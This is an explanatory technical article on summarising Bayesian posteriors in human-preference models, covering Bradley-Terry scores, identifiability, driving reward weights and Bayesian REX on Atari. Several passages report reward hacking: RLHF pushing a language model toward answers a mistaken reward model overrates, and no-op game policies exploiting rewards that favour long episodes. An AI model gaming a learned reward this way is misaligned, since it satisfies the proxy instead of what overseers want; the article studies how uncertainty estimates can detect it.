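# Reporting posterior uncertainty in models of human preferences

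## What a posterior over preference parameters is and what can be reported from it

A preference model is a statistical model that gives the probability that a person prefers one option to another. The options may be two chatbot answers or two paths for a robot arm. Engineers fit the model to choices people have made between such pairs, then use it to rank options, predict new choices, and train other systems. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that a preference model scores highly.

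Fitting a preference model usually produces a point estimate, which is a single set of parameter values. It can instead produce a posterior, a probability distribution over parameter values obtained by updating a starting distribution, the prior, on the observed choices. Nobody can read a distribution over thousands of parameters directly, so anyone who wants to use one has to summarise it first, and different summaries suit different questions.

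### From one comparison to a posterior

Suppose that a person reads answers A and B to the same question and picks A. The Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, gives the answers scores a and b and sets the probability of that choice to

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, called the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

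For a whole dataset, the likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to all the observed choices together. If the choices are independent given the scores, the likelihood is the product of σ(winner's score − loser's score) over all comparisons. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the set of scores that maximizes this product. In a constructed example, four people compare A with B and three pick A. If d is A's score minus B's, the likelihood is σ(d)³ × (1 − σ(d)), which peaks where σ(d) = 3/4, at d ≈ 1.10.

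If all four had picked A, the likelihood would have no peak. It would keep rising as the gap grew, so the estimate would be infinite. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give the general condition, due to Ford, that a finite estimate exists only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. Small datasets often do not meet this condition.

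A prior removes the problem. The Stanford course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* give each score an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Its normalizing constant has no closed form, so software either draws samples from the posterior or fits a normal distribution centered at its peak (the Laplace approximation).

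In the three-to-one example, the posterior for the gap peaks at 0.68, which is the posterior mode, or MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate. The posterior mean is slightly higher, at 0.75, because the distribution is skewed to the right. Both are well below the maximum-likelihood value of 1.10 because four answers are too few to outweigh a prior centred on no difference. With thirty wins in forty, the mode would be 1.03. With four wins in four, it would be 1.48, whereas the maximum-likelihood estimate would be infinite.

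Many engineers use a prior without calling it one. They routinely add a penalty on the squared scores to the log-likelihood to limit overfitting, which gives exactly the MAP estimate under a normal prior. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, tested several proposed priors against four criteria, including that swapping two teams or dropping one should not change the form of the prior. Several failed at least one criterion, but the normal prior and a generalised logistic prior met all four. Fang and colleagues describe the MAP estimate under the generalised logistic prior as maximum likelihood on a dataset with some fictitious comparisons added.

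### Strengths, feature weights and network weights

The scores can come from three kinds of parameter, and what a posterior means depends on which.

The oldest version has one strength parameter per item. It suits a fixed list of items that are often compared with each other. For example, the Chatbot Arena dataset has 136,000 comparisons among 53 language models, according to figures collected by Fang and colleagues. Each parameter describes one identifiable item, so its posterior is easy to interpret.

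A linear model describes each option by features, such as a robot's speed or its distance from an obstacle, and computes the option's score as a weighted sum of them. The parameters are the weights. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this turns the Bradley-Terry model into a logistic regression on the feature differences between the two options. The model can score an option that nobody has compared, and the posterior describes how much people care about each feature.

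Reward models for language models use a neural network to score a prompt and answer together. The usual method is to take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a head that produces a single number. Sharing one function across all responses is almost unavoidable here. HH-RLHF, a dataset of judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness, has 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses, so a response appears on average in one comparison, far too few to estimate a separate strength for each. Readers cannot interpret individual network weights, so a posterior over them is informative only once it is translated into a posterior over rewards or reward gaps.

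### The possible reports

The table lists the common summaries and their values in the three-to-one example. All of them describe the gap between A and B except the covariance, which describes the two scores.

| Report | Question it answers | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | What single value lies at the centre of the plausible ones? | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation | How far from the mean do plausible values typically lie? | 0.89 |
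| Covariance | Do errors in two parameters move together? | 0.30 between a and b |
| 95% credible interval | Which range holds 95% of the posterior probability? | −0.9 to 2.6 |
| Samples | What do whole sets of plausible parameters look like? | a list of draws, one in five with a negative gap |
| Tail quantile (5%) | How low could the gap plausibly be? | −0.66 |
| Predictive preference probability | How likely is the next person to pick A? | 66% |

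The probability that most people prefer A is easy to confuse with the probability that the next person picks A. The first is 80% here, because four fifths of the posterior samples have a positive gap d. The second is only 66%, because even when most people prefer A, a sizeable minority chooses B. This second, predictive probability is the average of σ(d) over the posterior. It generally differs from the plug-in probability, which is σ(d) calculated from a single estimate of d.

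Published reports omit covariance more often than any other item, and this can mislead readers. In the example, each score has a posterior standard deviation of 0.84. A reader who assumed the scores were independent would calculate a standard deviation of 1.18 for the gap, but the correct value is 0.89 because the scores are positively correlated. Reporting samples avoids this problem, since each draw is a complete set of parameters and anyone can use the draws to compute whatever quantity a decision needs. Some methods attach importance weights to the draws, so some count more than others.

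### What comparisons cannot determine

Adding 10 to both scores leaves every probability the same, so people's choices carry no information about the overall level of the scores, however many people answer. Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, show that the posterior therefore splits into a part informed by the data and a part for the overall level, which is the same as its prior. For the same reason, *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) points out that a common prior mean shifts all the scores without affecting anyone's chance of winning.

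This makes the spread of a single score a poor guide to how much has been learned. Suppose A wins 3,000 comparisons out of 4,000 instead of three out of four. The standard deviation of the gap falls from 0.89 to about 0.04. The standard deviation of A's own score falls only from 0.84 to 0.71, and it can go no lower because the remaining uncertainty is prior uncertainty about the level. A reader who saw only the standard deviation of A's score would conclude that the 4,000 comparisons had provided almost no information about A.

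Analysts usually fix the level by convention, by making the scores sum to zero or by setting a reference item's score to zero. The convention changes the reported spread. With the same four answers and the same posterior for the gap, the standard deviation of A's score is 0.44 if the two scores sum to zero and 0.89 if B is the reference.

Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, found this in real data. In a survey at Carnegie Mellon University during the COVID-19 pandemic, 52 respondents made 750 comparisons among 21 online activities. The software used the first activity in the file, "Virtual Meeting", as its reference, which appeared in only 8 comparisons. This fixed the score of "Virtual Meeting" at zero with no uncertainty and widened the intervals of the other twenty so much that it was hard to tell which activities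 people preferred. With scores summing to zero instead, "Virtual Meeting" had the wide interval and most of the others narrowed. These intervals came from maximum likelihood, but the arithmetic is the same for a posterior. Wu and colleagues prove that the sum-to-zero rule gives the smallest total variance across scores, and they recommend it. The rule is still a convention, because the estimated gaps between scores and their uncertainty are identical under either rule.

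The scale of the scores is just as arbitrary. In the probability σ((a − b)/τ), the temperature τ represents the noise in people's answers, and multiplying every score and τ by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged. A gap of 2 with standard deviation 0.5 at τ = 1 and a gap of 20 with standard deviation 5 at τ = 10 therefore describe the same beliefs about what people will choose. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) explains that a careful player with little at stake behaves exactly like an erratic player with a great deal at stake. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) concludes that any claim about the right temperature is meaningless until someone fixes the reward scale.

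Most reward models set τ to 1 without comment, which puts the scores in units of log-odds. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), on personalising language models from pairwise choices, instead fixes the scale of the reward weights, requiring them to be non-negative and sum to one, and estimates τ from the data. Both conventions are workable, but a standard deviation of 0.5 under one is not comparable with a standard deviation of 0.5 under the other.

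Other gaps in the data depend on the design of the study. If every longer answer also cites more sources, and always in the same proportion, the choices can identify only one combination of the weights on length and citations. Liu and colleagues state the general rule that comparisons identify only those directions of the weights that change some reward difference. Along the other directions, the posterior stays as wide as the prior, so if the prior is narrow, the posterior will look as if the data had informed it.

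*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a harder case, in which people who label answers may not look closely and may fall back on a default such as picking the first answer. The paper proves that for any candidate set of rewards and any assumed levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choice probabilities exactly. Neither a prior nor more ordinary comparisons can then recover what people would prefer on reflection. Separating reward from inattention requires information from outside the comparisons.

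A posterior standard deviation of 0.3 for a reward parameter is hard to interpret unless the reader also knows how the analyst fixed the level of the rewards, what noise the model assumes and what the prior was. Reward gaps and preference probabilities are easier to compare across analyses because neither depends on the arbitrary additive constant, and preference probabilities don't depend on the arbitrary scale either.

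### Two predictions of 50%

Suppose a preference model gives a 50% chance that one answer is preferred to the other in each of two pairs (the numbers are again constructed). Nobody has compared the answers in the first pair, so that 50% comes only from the prior. A thousand people have compared the answers in the second pair, and they split 500 to 500.

For both pairs, the best single estimate of the gap is zero and the predictive probability is 50%, but the posteriors have very different widths. The 95% credible interval for the share of people who prefer the first answer runs from 6% to 94% for the unstudied pair and from 47% to 53% for the well-studied pair.

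The uncertainty about the unstudied pair is partly epistemic, meaning that it concerns the parameters and more comparisons would reduce it. The uncertainty about the evenly split pair is almost entirely aleatoric. It comes from variation in the answers themselves and would remain even if the parameters were known. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates this with a coin. The probability of heads is one half both when we know nothing about the coin's bias and when we are certain it is fair. Averaging over the posterior removes the difference between these two cases, and a MAP estimate does not capture it either.

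A standard formula separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing uncertainty methods in reward models, gives it for preference labels: the total variance of an answer equals the variance of the preference probability across the posterior (epistemic) plus the average variance of the answer at fixed parameters (aleatoric). A 50% prediction always has a total variance of 0.25. The epistemic part is 0.07 for the unstudied pair and below 0.001 for the evenly split pair.

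The distinction matters when someone has to decide what to do next. For example, it makes sense to spend an annotation budget on the unstudied pair, since money spent on the other would be wasted. The two cases are equivalent if the only task is to guess the next person's choice, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede.

The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty also depends on the model. An even split may come from a thousand people who are each indifferent or from two opposing camps of five hundred who each feel strongly, and a Bradley-Terry model with one score per answer cannot distinguish these cases. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined two datasets in which several people had rated the same items, and found that disagreement often formed clusters or opposite poles instead of scattering around a mean. A model given each person's camp would predict most of those choices,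 so more data could explain variation that had looked irreducible.

A posterior does not account for the chance that the model itself is wrong. Bradley-Terry scores rank all options in a single order, so they cannot represent people who on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Given enough data from such people, the posterior narrows around the best-fitting scores even if they fit poorly, so a narrow posterior is not evidence that the model fits.

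### Why standard RLHF keeps a point estimate

Standard RLHF trains its reward model by maximum likelihood, using small batches of comparisons, and keeps the single set of weights that results. One reason is that sampling a posterior takes a lot of computation on large datasets, even for models far simpler than a language model. The Stanford slides therefore recommend maximum likelihood for production datasets, which they put at 10,000 to more than 100,000 comparisons. Another reason is that the reinforcement-learning algorithm in the next stage needs only one number per answer.

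As a result, a reward that the reward model has good evidence for can't be distinguished from one it has extrapolated. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) observes that training then treats the predicted rewards as ground truth and can push a language model towards answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

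## Reward weights for robots and game agents, summarised from samples

A linear reward model with a handful of features has few enough parameters that a program can sample its whole posterior. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues did this in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017) to learn how people would like a car to drive. Their program shows a person two short simulated paths for the same car, with a second car on the road, and asks which they prefer. It then uses the answers so far to compute the next pair.

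Each path has five features: how close the car comes to the edge of the road, how well it keeps to its lane, its speed, its heading, and how close it comes to the other car. A path's score is the weighted sum of its features, so the parameters are the five weights. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used four similar features and computed ten questions at a time, because computing them one at a time took an average of 79 seconds per driving question and up to 189 seconds per question in other simulated tasks. The batch versions took about 4 to 6 seconds per question.

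Both papers limit the weight vector to a length of 1 or less because doubling every weight never changes which of two paths scores higher. But when answers are noisy, the length sets the noise level, as the temperature did earlier, so the limit also caps how consistent the modelled person can be. If the features of two paths differ by a vector of length 1, no permitted weights give a preference probability above σ(1), or 73%.

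To speed up sampling, both papers replace the logistic likelihood σ(x) with min(1, eˣ), where x is the score of the chosen path minus the score of the rejected one. A weight vector keeps its full probability if it fits an answer and loses some if it doesn't. With this change, the all-zero vector counts as fitting every answer, so it is always at the peak of the posterior, tied with any other vector that fits them all. A MAP estimate would therefore be useless, since it could be the all-zero vector, which describes a person who cares about nothing.

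### Metropolis sampling

Metropolis sampling, the oldest form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), draws from a posterior without needing its normalizing constant. It works as follows:

1. Start from some weight vector w.
2. Propose a new vector w′ by adding a small random step to w.
3. Divide the prior times the likelihood at w′ by the same product at w. The unknown constant cancels.
4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below the ratio, move to w′; otherwise stay at w.
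5. Record the current vector, even if it is the same as before, and return to step 2.

The chain always moves to a proposed vector that is more probable than the current one, and moves to one that is a quarter as probable one time in four. In the long run, the time it spends in each region is proportional to the region's posterior probability, so the recorded vectors are samples from the posterior. Each sample has equal weight, unlike the weighted samples that some preference questionnaires use.

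The first draws depend on where the chain started, so analysts discard them as "burn-in". Neighbouring draws also resemble each other, because each is at most one small step from the last. This autocorrelation lowers the effective sample size. For example, if each draw has a correlation of 0.9 with the next and the correlation decays geometrically, 1,000 draws estimate a mean about as precisely as 53 independent draws.

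The step size affects how severe the problem is. Tiny steps barely move the chain, and large ones mostly propose improbable values, so the chain stays where it is. Both driving papers use an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, which adjusts the steps based on the draws so far. Bıyık and Sadigh use 1,000 samples.

### The mean and its alignment with the true weights

Both papers mainly summarise the samples by their mean. To test the learned weights, the researchers simulate a person whose true weights they know and compute the alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights. It is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

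Sadigh and colleagues compute alignment by taking the cosine for each sample and averaging the results, whereas Bıyık and Sadigh average the samples first and take the cosine of the mean. Scattered samples lower the first measure but not necessarily the second.

In the 2017 driving simulation, the average cosine started at 0, because the prior was symmetric, and rose towards 1 as answers arrived. After 200 answers, the samples lay close to the true weights. The method did better than both a method that picked driving scenarios at random and one that searched a fixed list of questions (paired t-statistics of 122 and 35).

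Bıyık and Sadigh used alignment to compare ways of choosing a batch. On a simple linear test system with noisy answers, asking one question at a time gave the best alignment for a given number of answers, and the best batch method came second. In two other tasks, landing a spacecraft and tossing a ball, the one-at-a-time method did worse than the batch methods, probably because its optimizer found poor questions. The simulated person made no mistakes in every task except the linear system, which made those tests easier than tests with real people would be.

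Alignment does not reliably indicate whether learned reward weights will produce the right behaviour. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) points out that different reward parameters can produce indistinguishable behaviour, and proposes learning the reward only up to a family of such parameters. Suppose a robot has two feasible paths, which differ by one unit of the first feature and match on the second. Weight vectors at +80 and −80 degrees from the first axis have a cosine of −0.94, yet both select the same path. Conversely, the weights (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.14) have a cosine of 0.99, but they rank two paths differently if one has 0.1 less of the first feature and 1 more of the second than the other.

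Alignment can be measured only in simulation, because nobody knows a real person's true weights. In their study with real people, Sadigh and colleagues asked each participant 10 questions, starting from a reference distribution instead of a uniform prior. Participants then rated drives on a seven-point scale and preferred the drive produced by their mean weights to those produced by perturbed versions of those weights. However, most participants ended up with very similar weights, so the study did not show that the method could personalise driving. The researchers attributed this to the limits of their features and simulator.

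### When the mean matches none of the samples

In a constructed example with two features, the posterior has two equally probable samples of length 1, at +60 and −60 degrees from the first axis. Their weights are (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), so the person likes the first feature equally in both samples but likes the second in one and dislikes it in the other. The mean is (0.5, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when rescaled to length 1. This describes a person who cares only about the first feature, although the person cares about the second feature in both samples.

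The rescaling also discards the mean's original length, which shows how much the samples disagree. For samples of length 1, the mean has length 1 if they all agree and length 0 if they cancel out completely. Here the length is 0.5. The total variance of the weights is 1 minus the square of that length, or 0.75.

This also explains the difference between the two alignment measures. If the true weights were (1, 0), the cosine of the mean would be 1 even though both samples are 60 degrees off, while the average cosine would be 0.5. For samples of length 1, the average cosine equals the cosine of the mean multiplied by the length of the mean, so the 2017 measure (the average cosine) reflects the spread of the samples, while the 2018 measure (the cosine of the mean) does not.

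Researchers can report the length of the mean for a real person because computing it does not require the true weights. In the driving papers, they would first need to rescale each sample to length 1. Vectors drawn uniformly from a four-dimensional unit ball have an average length of 0.8, so without rescaling, the mean's length could be well below 1 even if every sample pointed the same way.

A two-peaked posterior like this one can come from ordinary data. Suppose a person answers 400 questions, each comparing two paths that match on the second feature, and 300 times picks the path with 2.2 more of the first. As in the three-to-one example earlier, the best-fitting reward gap is 1.10, so the first weight must be about 0.5. The answers contain no information about the second weight. If the analyst requires the weight vector to have length 1, the second weight has to be about +0.87 or −0.87,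 which gives two peaks. The rescaled mean, (1, 0), predicts that the person picks the path with more of the first feature 90% of the time, whereas both samples predict the observed 75%.

If the length can be anything up to 1, as in the driving papers, the second weight can lie anywhere between those two values and the posterior is a single ridge. More generally, the posterior that Sadigh and colleagues use can't have two separate peaks because it is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards along any straight line.

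A posterior with two peaks is also hard to sample. In the example, a chain taking small steps has to move between the peaks through the region around (1, 0), where the posterior is about 10¹⁶ times lower. It would stay at whichever peak it reached first, so its draws would have a tiny spread and a mean of length close to 1. The usual check is to run several chains from different starting points and see whether they agree.

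### Separate plots of each weight

Both papers plot the distribution of each weight separately. Sadigh and colleagues show the five weights after 200 simulated answers. Bıyık and Sadigh plot the four weights for ten real people after 150 answers each, in the driving task and in a task where a robot tosses a ball towards one of two baskets.

In the driving task, eight people had similar, narrow distributions that matched normal driving. The other two had wider distributions. One preferred a collision to leaving the road, while the other regarded some collisions as near-misses and accepted them for the sake of speed. The tossing task produced four groups. Two had similar preferences, but one had much wider distributions, which Bıyık and Sadigh attribute to people who were unsure how to compare throws that landed between the baskets. Bıyık and Sadigh judged that 70 answers were enough for sensible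 driving and 100 for reasonable convergence in tossing.

A distribution can be wide even when the person is sure of their preferences, for instance because they answer consistently by a rule that the features cannot express. The driver who distinguished near-misses from real collisions may be an example, because a single weight on distance cannot represent a sharp threshold. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* makes the general point that hand-coded features can give inaccurate models of what users want.

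Separate plots of each weight also leave out the covariance. In a constructed example, two weights each have a standard deviation of 0.2. If their correlation is −0.9, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.09 and their difference has one of 0.39. If the correlation is +0.9, the two figures swap. The separate plots can look identical in both cases. The advantage of a path that gains one unit on both features depends on the sum, so readers can't tell from these plots whether that advantage is well established or very uncertain.

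Posteriors with two peaks cause a similar problem. Suppose each of two weights has peaks at +0.6 and −0.6. The person might like both features or dislike both under one posterior, but like one and dislike the other under a second. Plotting each weight separately gives the same pair of plots for both posteriors, and both have a mean of zero.

Plotting the weights in pairs would show these differences. Sadigh and colleagues plotted the heading weight against each of the other four, both before any answers and after the last one. Those are four of the ten possible pairs, and publishing the samples would let readers plot the rest.

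### Bayesian Reward Extrapolation

The driving papers rely on a few hand-chosen features. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, extended posterior sampling to Atari games, where the input is the screen image. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), learns from comparisons between recorded games, called demonstrations. A demonstration's return is the sum of the rewards of its frames, and the method applies the Bradley-Terry model to the difference between two returns.

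Earlier Bayesian methods treated every action in a demonstration as evidence about the reward. To judge whether an action was sensible under a proposed reward, they had to work out how an expert would play under that reward. In an Atari game, this takes more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor for a single sample. Comparisons between demonstrations avoid this training because the likelihood depends only on the returns of the existing demonstrations.

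Computing those returns is still expensive if every weight of a neural network can change between samples. Brown and colleagues therefore split the work:

1. They train a network to convert each game state, a stack of four consecutive frames, into 64 numbers. The training tasks include reconstructing the image, predicting the next state, identifying the action between two states, estimating the time between them, and predicting which of two clips ranks higher.
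2. They freeze the network. The reward of a state is now a weighted sum of its 64 features, and only these last-layer weights remain to be learned.
3. They add up the features over each demonstration once and store the totals. The return of a demonstration is the weight vector w multiplied by its total.
4. They run Metropolis sampling on w, which they keep at a length of exactly 1.

Each proposal now costs only a few multiplications. With 66 comparisons, an ordinary laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

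The same method gives the return of any policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Brown and colleagues run the policy 100 times and average its feature totals. Multiplying this average by each sampled w gives a distribution of returns, one per sample, without running the policy again. They report the mean of this distribution and its 5% quantile, the value that 95% of the samples exceed.

The two-sample example from earlier shows why the mean is not enough. Suppose one policy has feature totals of (1, 0) and another has (1.2, 2). The first returns 0.5 under both samples. The second returns 2.33 under one sample and −1.13 under the other, for a mean of 0.6. The second policy is riskier and has the higher mean, but its 5% quantile is −1.13, compared with 0.5 for the first. For a similar reason, some methods for training language models subtract a penalty for spread from the reward.

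The quantile covers uncertainty about the reward but not luck in the game, because the 100 runs have already been averaged. If the model and the sampler are right, the policy's true expected return has a 5% posterior probability of being below the quantile.

### The Atari results

Brown and colleagues tested the method on five games. For each game, they used 12 demonstrations by partly trained agents, which were far from expert, and ranked them by the true game score. The learner did not see the scores. Because the comparisons came from the scores rather than from human judges, they contained no errors.

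New agents trained on the posterior mean reward beat the best demonstration in all five games. In three games they also beat T-REX, an earlier method that trains a reward network by maximum likelihood and keeps a point estimate.

In Breakout, the agents trained on the posterior mean and the MAP estimate scored about the same, 391 and 393. In Enduro, a racing game, the mean agent scored 488 and the MAP agent scored 135. Two tables in the appendix reverse these labels, but a separate evaluation of both Enduro agents supports the main table, with scores of 497 for the mean and 134 for the MAP.

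Brown and colleagues tested the quantile on four agents, A to D, saved at successive stages of training on the true score, and on a "no-op" policy that never presses a button. Doing nothing keeps an episode running for a very long time in some games, so this policy can exploit a reward model that has learned to assign high reward to long games. The table compares the no-op policy with D, the most trained of the four agents, and also includes the Breakout agent trained on the MAP reward.

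| Game | Policy | Mean return | 5% quantile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | No-op | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | No-op | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout | MAP agent | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Seaquest | D | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest | No-op | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |
| Enduro | D | 526.2 | 192.9 | 200 |
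| Enduro | No-op | 245.9 | −31.7 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | D | 150.5 | 63.8 | 598 |
| Space Invaders | No-op | 18.8 | 3.8 | 0 |

In every game, the quantile and the mean ranked agents A to D in the same order, which was correct apart from a near-tie in Seaquest. In Enduro and Space Invaders, the mean alone was enough to rank the no-op policy last.

In the other three games, the no-op policy had a higher mean than D. The quantile succeeded most clearly in Beam Rider, where it was 31.5 for D and −1,557 for no-op. In Breakout, no-op's quantile was below D's but still above that of A, the weakest agent. The quantile failed in Seaquest, where no-op had by far the highest quantile as well as the highest mean.

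Episode length explains much of this. The Beam Rider no-op episode lasts 99,994 steps, against about 3,000 for D. The mean return per step is only 0.001 for no-op, compared with 0.019 for D, but the small no-op reward adds up over the long episode. That reward is also positive in some samples and negative in others, and the episode's length magnifies this difference too, which produces the very low quantile.

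In Seaquest, no-op and D both earn about 0.025 per step. Almost all the samples assign a positive reward to doing nothing, so the quantile grows with episode length, as the mean does. A low quantile can help identify a policy that the samples disagree about, but not one that nearly all of them overrate.

The Breakout agent trained on the MAP reward shows the opposite error. It scored ten times as much as D but had the lowest quantile of the Breakout policies. The best Breakout demonstration scored only 32, so no demonstration showed an agent hitting the top layers of bricks. Brown and colleagues explain that the rankings therefore could not rule out a reward for hitting only the lower layers. The quantile was low because the policy was unfamiliar, and the quantile alone cannot distinguish an unfamiliar policy that plays well from one that exploits the learned reward.

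Separate quantiles for each policy's return also don't give the probability that one policy is better than another, because the two returns can vary together across samples. Subtracting one policy's feature totals from the other's and multiplying the result by each sampled weight vector would give the distribution of the difference in return.

### What the low quantile depends on

Brown and colleagues say their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the sampler explores the posterior quickly and the preferences are accurate. The Atari comparisons were accurate by design, so the experiments mainly test the other two conditions.

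The features matter because the posterior covers only the last 64 weights and treats the rest of the network as certain. This assumption is correct in small grid worlds with four known features. In those worlds, the return of an agent following the posterior mean was 1.80 below that of the best possible policy after learning from 2 ranked demonstrations, and 0.006 below after learning from 30.

In Atari, the result depends heavily on how the features were trained. When Brown and colleagues left out the ranking task, the Enduro agents scored zero and the Beam Rider agents scored less than 200. With the ranking task alone, the Enduro agents scored over 470 and the Beam Rider agents over 3,800. The spread of the last-layer weights does not reflect uncertainty about which of these feature sets to use.

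Even with good features, twelve demonstrations are too few to determine all 64 weights. The differences between their feature totals span at most 11 dimensions of a 64-dimensional space, so comparing them gives no information about at least 53 directions of the weight vector. In those directions, the posterior comes from the prior and the vector's fixed length. A policy that differs from the demonstrations mainly in those directions will have a wide range of possible returns, whether it plays well or badly.

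The prior can also favour rewards that increase with episode length. Brown and colleagues require the worst demonstration to have a non-negative return, and regard this as only a shift in the range of returns. That would be true if all episodes had the same length, but adding a constant to the reward of every step adds more to the return of a longer episode. If the better demonstrations are also longer, the comparisons do little to correct a reward that favours length.

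Tests on human play show the same bias. One of the researchers played Space Invaders in several deliberately odd ways. Hiding behind a barrier without shooting scored 0 points over 938 steps and had a quantile of 39.0. Shooting only at certain columns of aliens scored 315 points over 728 steps and had a quantile of 25.9. When Brown and colleagues considered only the first 600 steps of each game, the order reversed, with quantiles of 13.8 for hiding and 15.0 for shooting.

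Equal lengths did not fix every case. Over the first 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, an agent trained on the MAP reward from Bayesian REX scored 649 points, while an agent trained on the true score got 2,135. Yet the MAP-trained agent's quantile was 38.1, higher than both the other agent's quantile (19.5) and its mean (36.7). The MAP-trained agent had been optimised against a reward from the same posterior, so it could easily have learned behaviour that scores too highly under most of the samples.

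The sampler is harder to assess. Brown and colleagues ran 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every 20th, which leaves 9,750 draws. Each proposal turned the weight vector by only about 2 degrees in every game except Seaquest, where they used larger steps. A rough calculation from these settings suggests that the sampler explored slowly. In directions that the data don't constrain, draws 20 steps apart would have a correlation of about 0.98 even if the sampler accepted every proposal. The 9,750 draws would then be equivalent to roughly 80 independent draws, of which only about four would fall below the 5% quantile. That can be enough to estimate a mean, but a tail estimate based on four draws is unreliable.

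Different approximations to the posterior can also give opposite results in the tails. Brown and colleagues repeated the Seaquest test once with an ensemble of five separately trained networks and once with dropout, which switches off random weights to imitate sampling. Dropout gave the no-op policy the highest quantile, as Bayesian REX had. The ensemble gave it the lowest, but also ranked agent D below the much weaker agent A.

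Adding comparisons helped in cases where summarising the posterior differently could not. In Seaquest, Brown and colleagues added one no-op clip of 3,000 steps, ranked below the other demonstrations, and ran the sampler again. The no-op policy's mean fell from 2,472 to −322 and its quantile from 843 to −578. In Breakout, they added one game played by the no-op policy, ranked worst, and one played by the MAP agent, ranked best. The MAP agent's quantile rose from −370 to 289, and the no-op policy's fell to −13.5. In both games, the researchers already knew which policy's estimates were wrong when they added the comparisons.

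## Weighted samples in preference questionnaires

When Brown and colleagues added a comparison to their Atari data, they had to rerun Metropolis sampling, because every new comparison changes the posterior. Rerunning it is acceptable for recorded games, but a questionnaire that uses each answer to choose the next question has to update the posterior while someone waits. It can do this by keeping the existing samples and changing their weights.

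*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) presents a preference questionnaire called OPEN and tests it by asking people about news articles. A language model writes the questions, and a particle filter tracks how much the person cares about each feature of an article. The filter keeps a set of particles, each a sampled set of feature weights with an importance weight attached, and updates them after each answer.

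### From prior samples to posterior summaries

Let θ be the feature weights, p(θ) the prior and L(θ) the probability of the person's answers if θ is correct. The posterior average of any quantity f(θ) is

E[f] = ∫ f(θ) L(θ) p(θ) dθ / ∫ L(θ) p(θ) dθ.

Both integrals are averages over the prior. A program can therefore draw N samples from the prior and replace each integral with an average over the samples. The factor 1/N cancels, which leaves

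E[f] ≈ Σ Wᵢ f(θᵢ), where Wᵢ = L(θᵢ) / Σⱼ L(θⱼ).

The self-normalised importance-weighted estimator approximates the posterior expectation of a function f(θ) by averaging f over the particles, with each particle's importance weight divided by the sum of the weights. Setting f(θ) = θ gives the posterior mean, and setting f to the squared distance from that mean gives the variance. If f is the probability of a particular answer given θ, the estimate is the predictive preference probability. To find a quantile, the program sorts the particles by value and adds up their normalised weights until the total reaches the required share.

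In a constructed example, θ is a single feature weight with four equally likely values, and the program holds one particle at each. The person picks option A over option B, which has one less unit of the feature.

| θ | Probability of picking A | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.113 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.210 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.307 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.370 |

The answer moves the mean from 0.5 to 0.934 and reduces the standard deviation from 1.118 to 1.014. The posterior median is 1 and the 5% quantile is −1. The predictive probability that the person would give the same answer again is 0.686, compared with a plug-in probability of 0.718 at the mean.

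### Bias and the proposal distribution

The estimator is a ratio, and it is biased when the number of particles is finite. Its denominator is the average weight before normalisation, which Sørensen, Stein and colleagues (2024) note in *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* is an unbiased estimate of the probability of the data. The numerator is also unbiased for the quantity it estimates, but a ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased.

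The example shows the direction of the bias if the program draws its particles at random from the four values. With a single draw, the importance weight is always 1, so the estimate is just the draw itself and averages 0.5, the prior mean. With two draws it averages 0.728. The usual approximation for larger N is

bias ≈ −E[L(θ)² (f(θ) − μ)] / (N × E[L(θ)]²),

where μ is the correct posterior average and the expectations are over the prior. Here this comes to about −0.35/N. With 100 particles the bias is −0.0035, while the random error has a standard deviation of about 0.1. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N and the random error only in proportion to 1/√N, so the bias rarely matters in practice.

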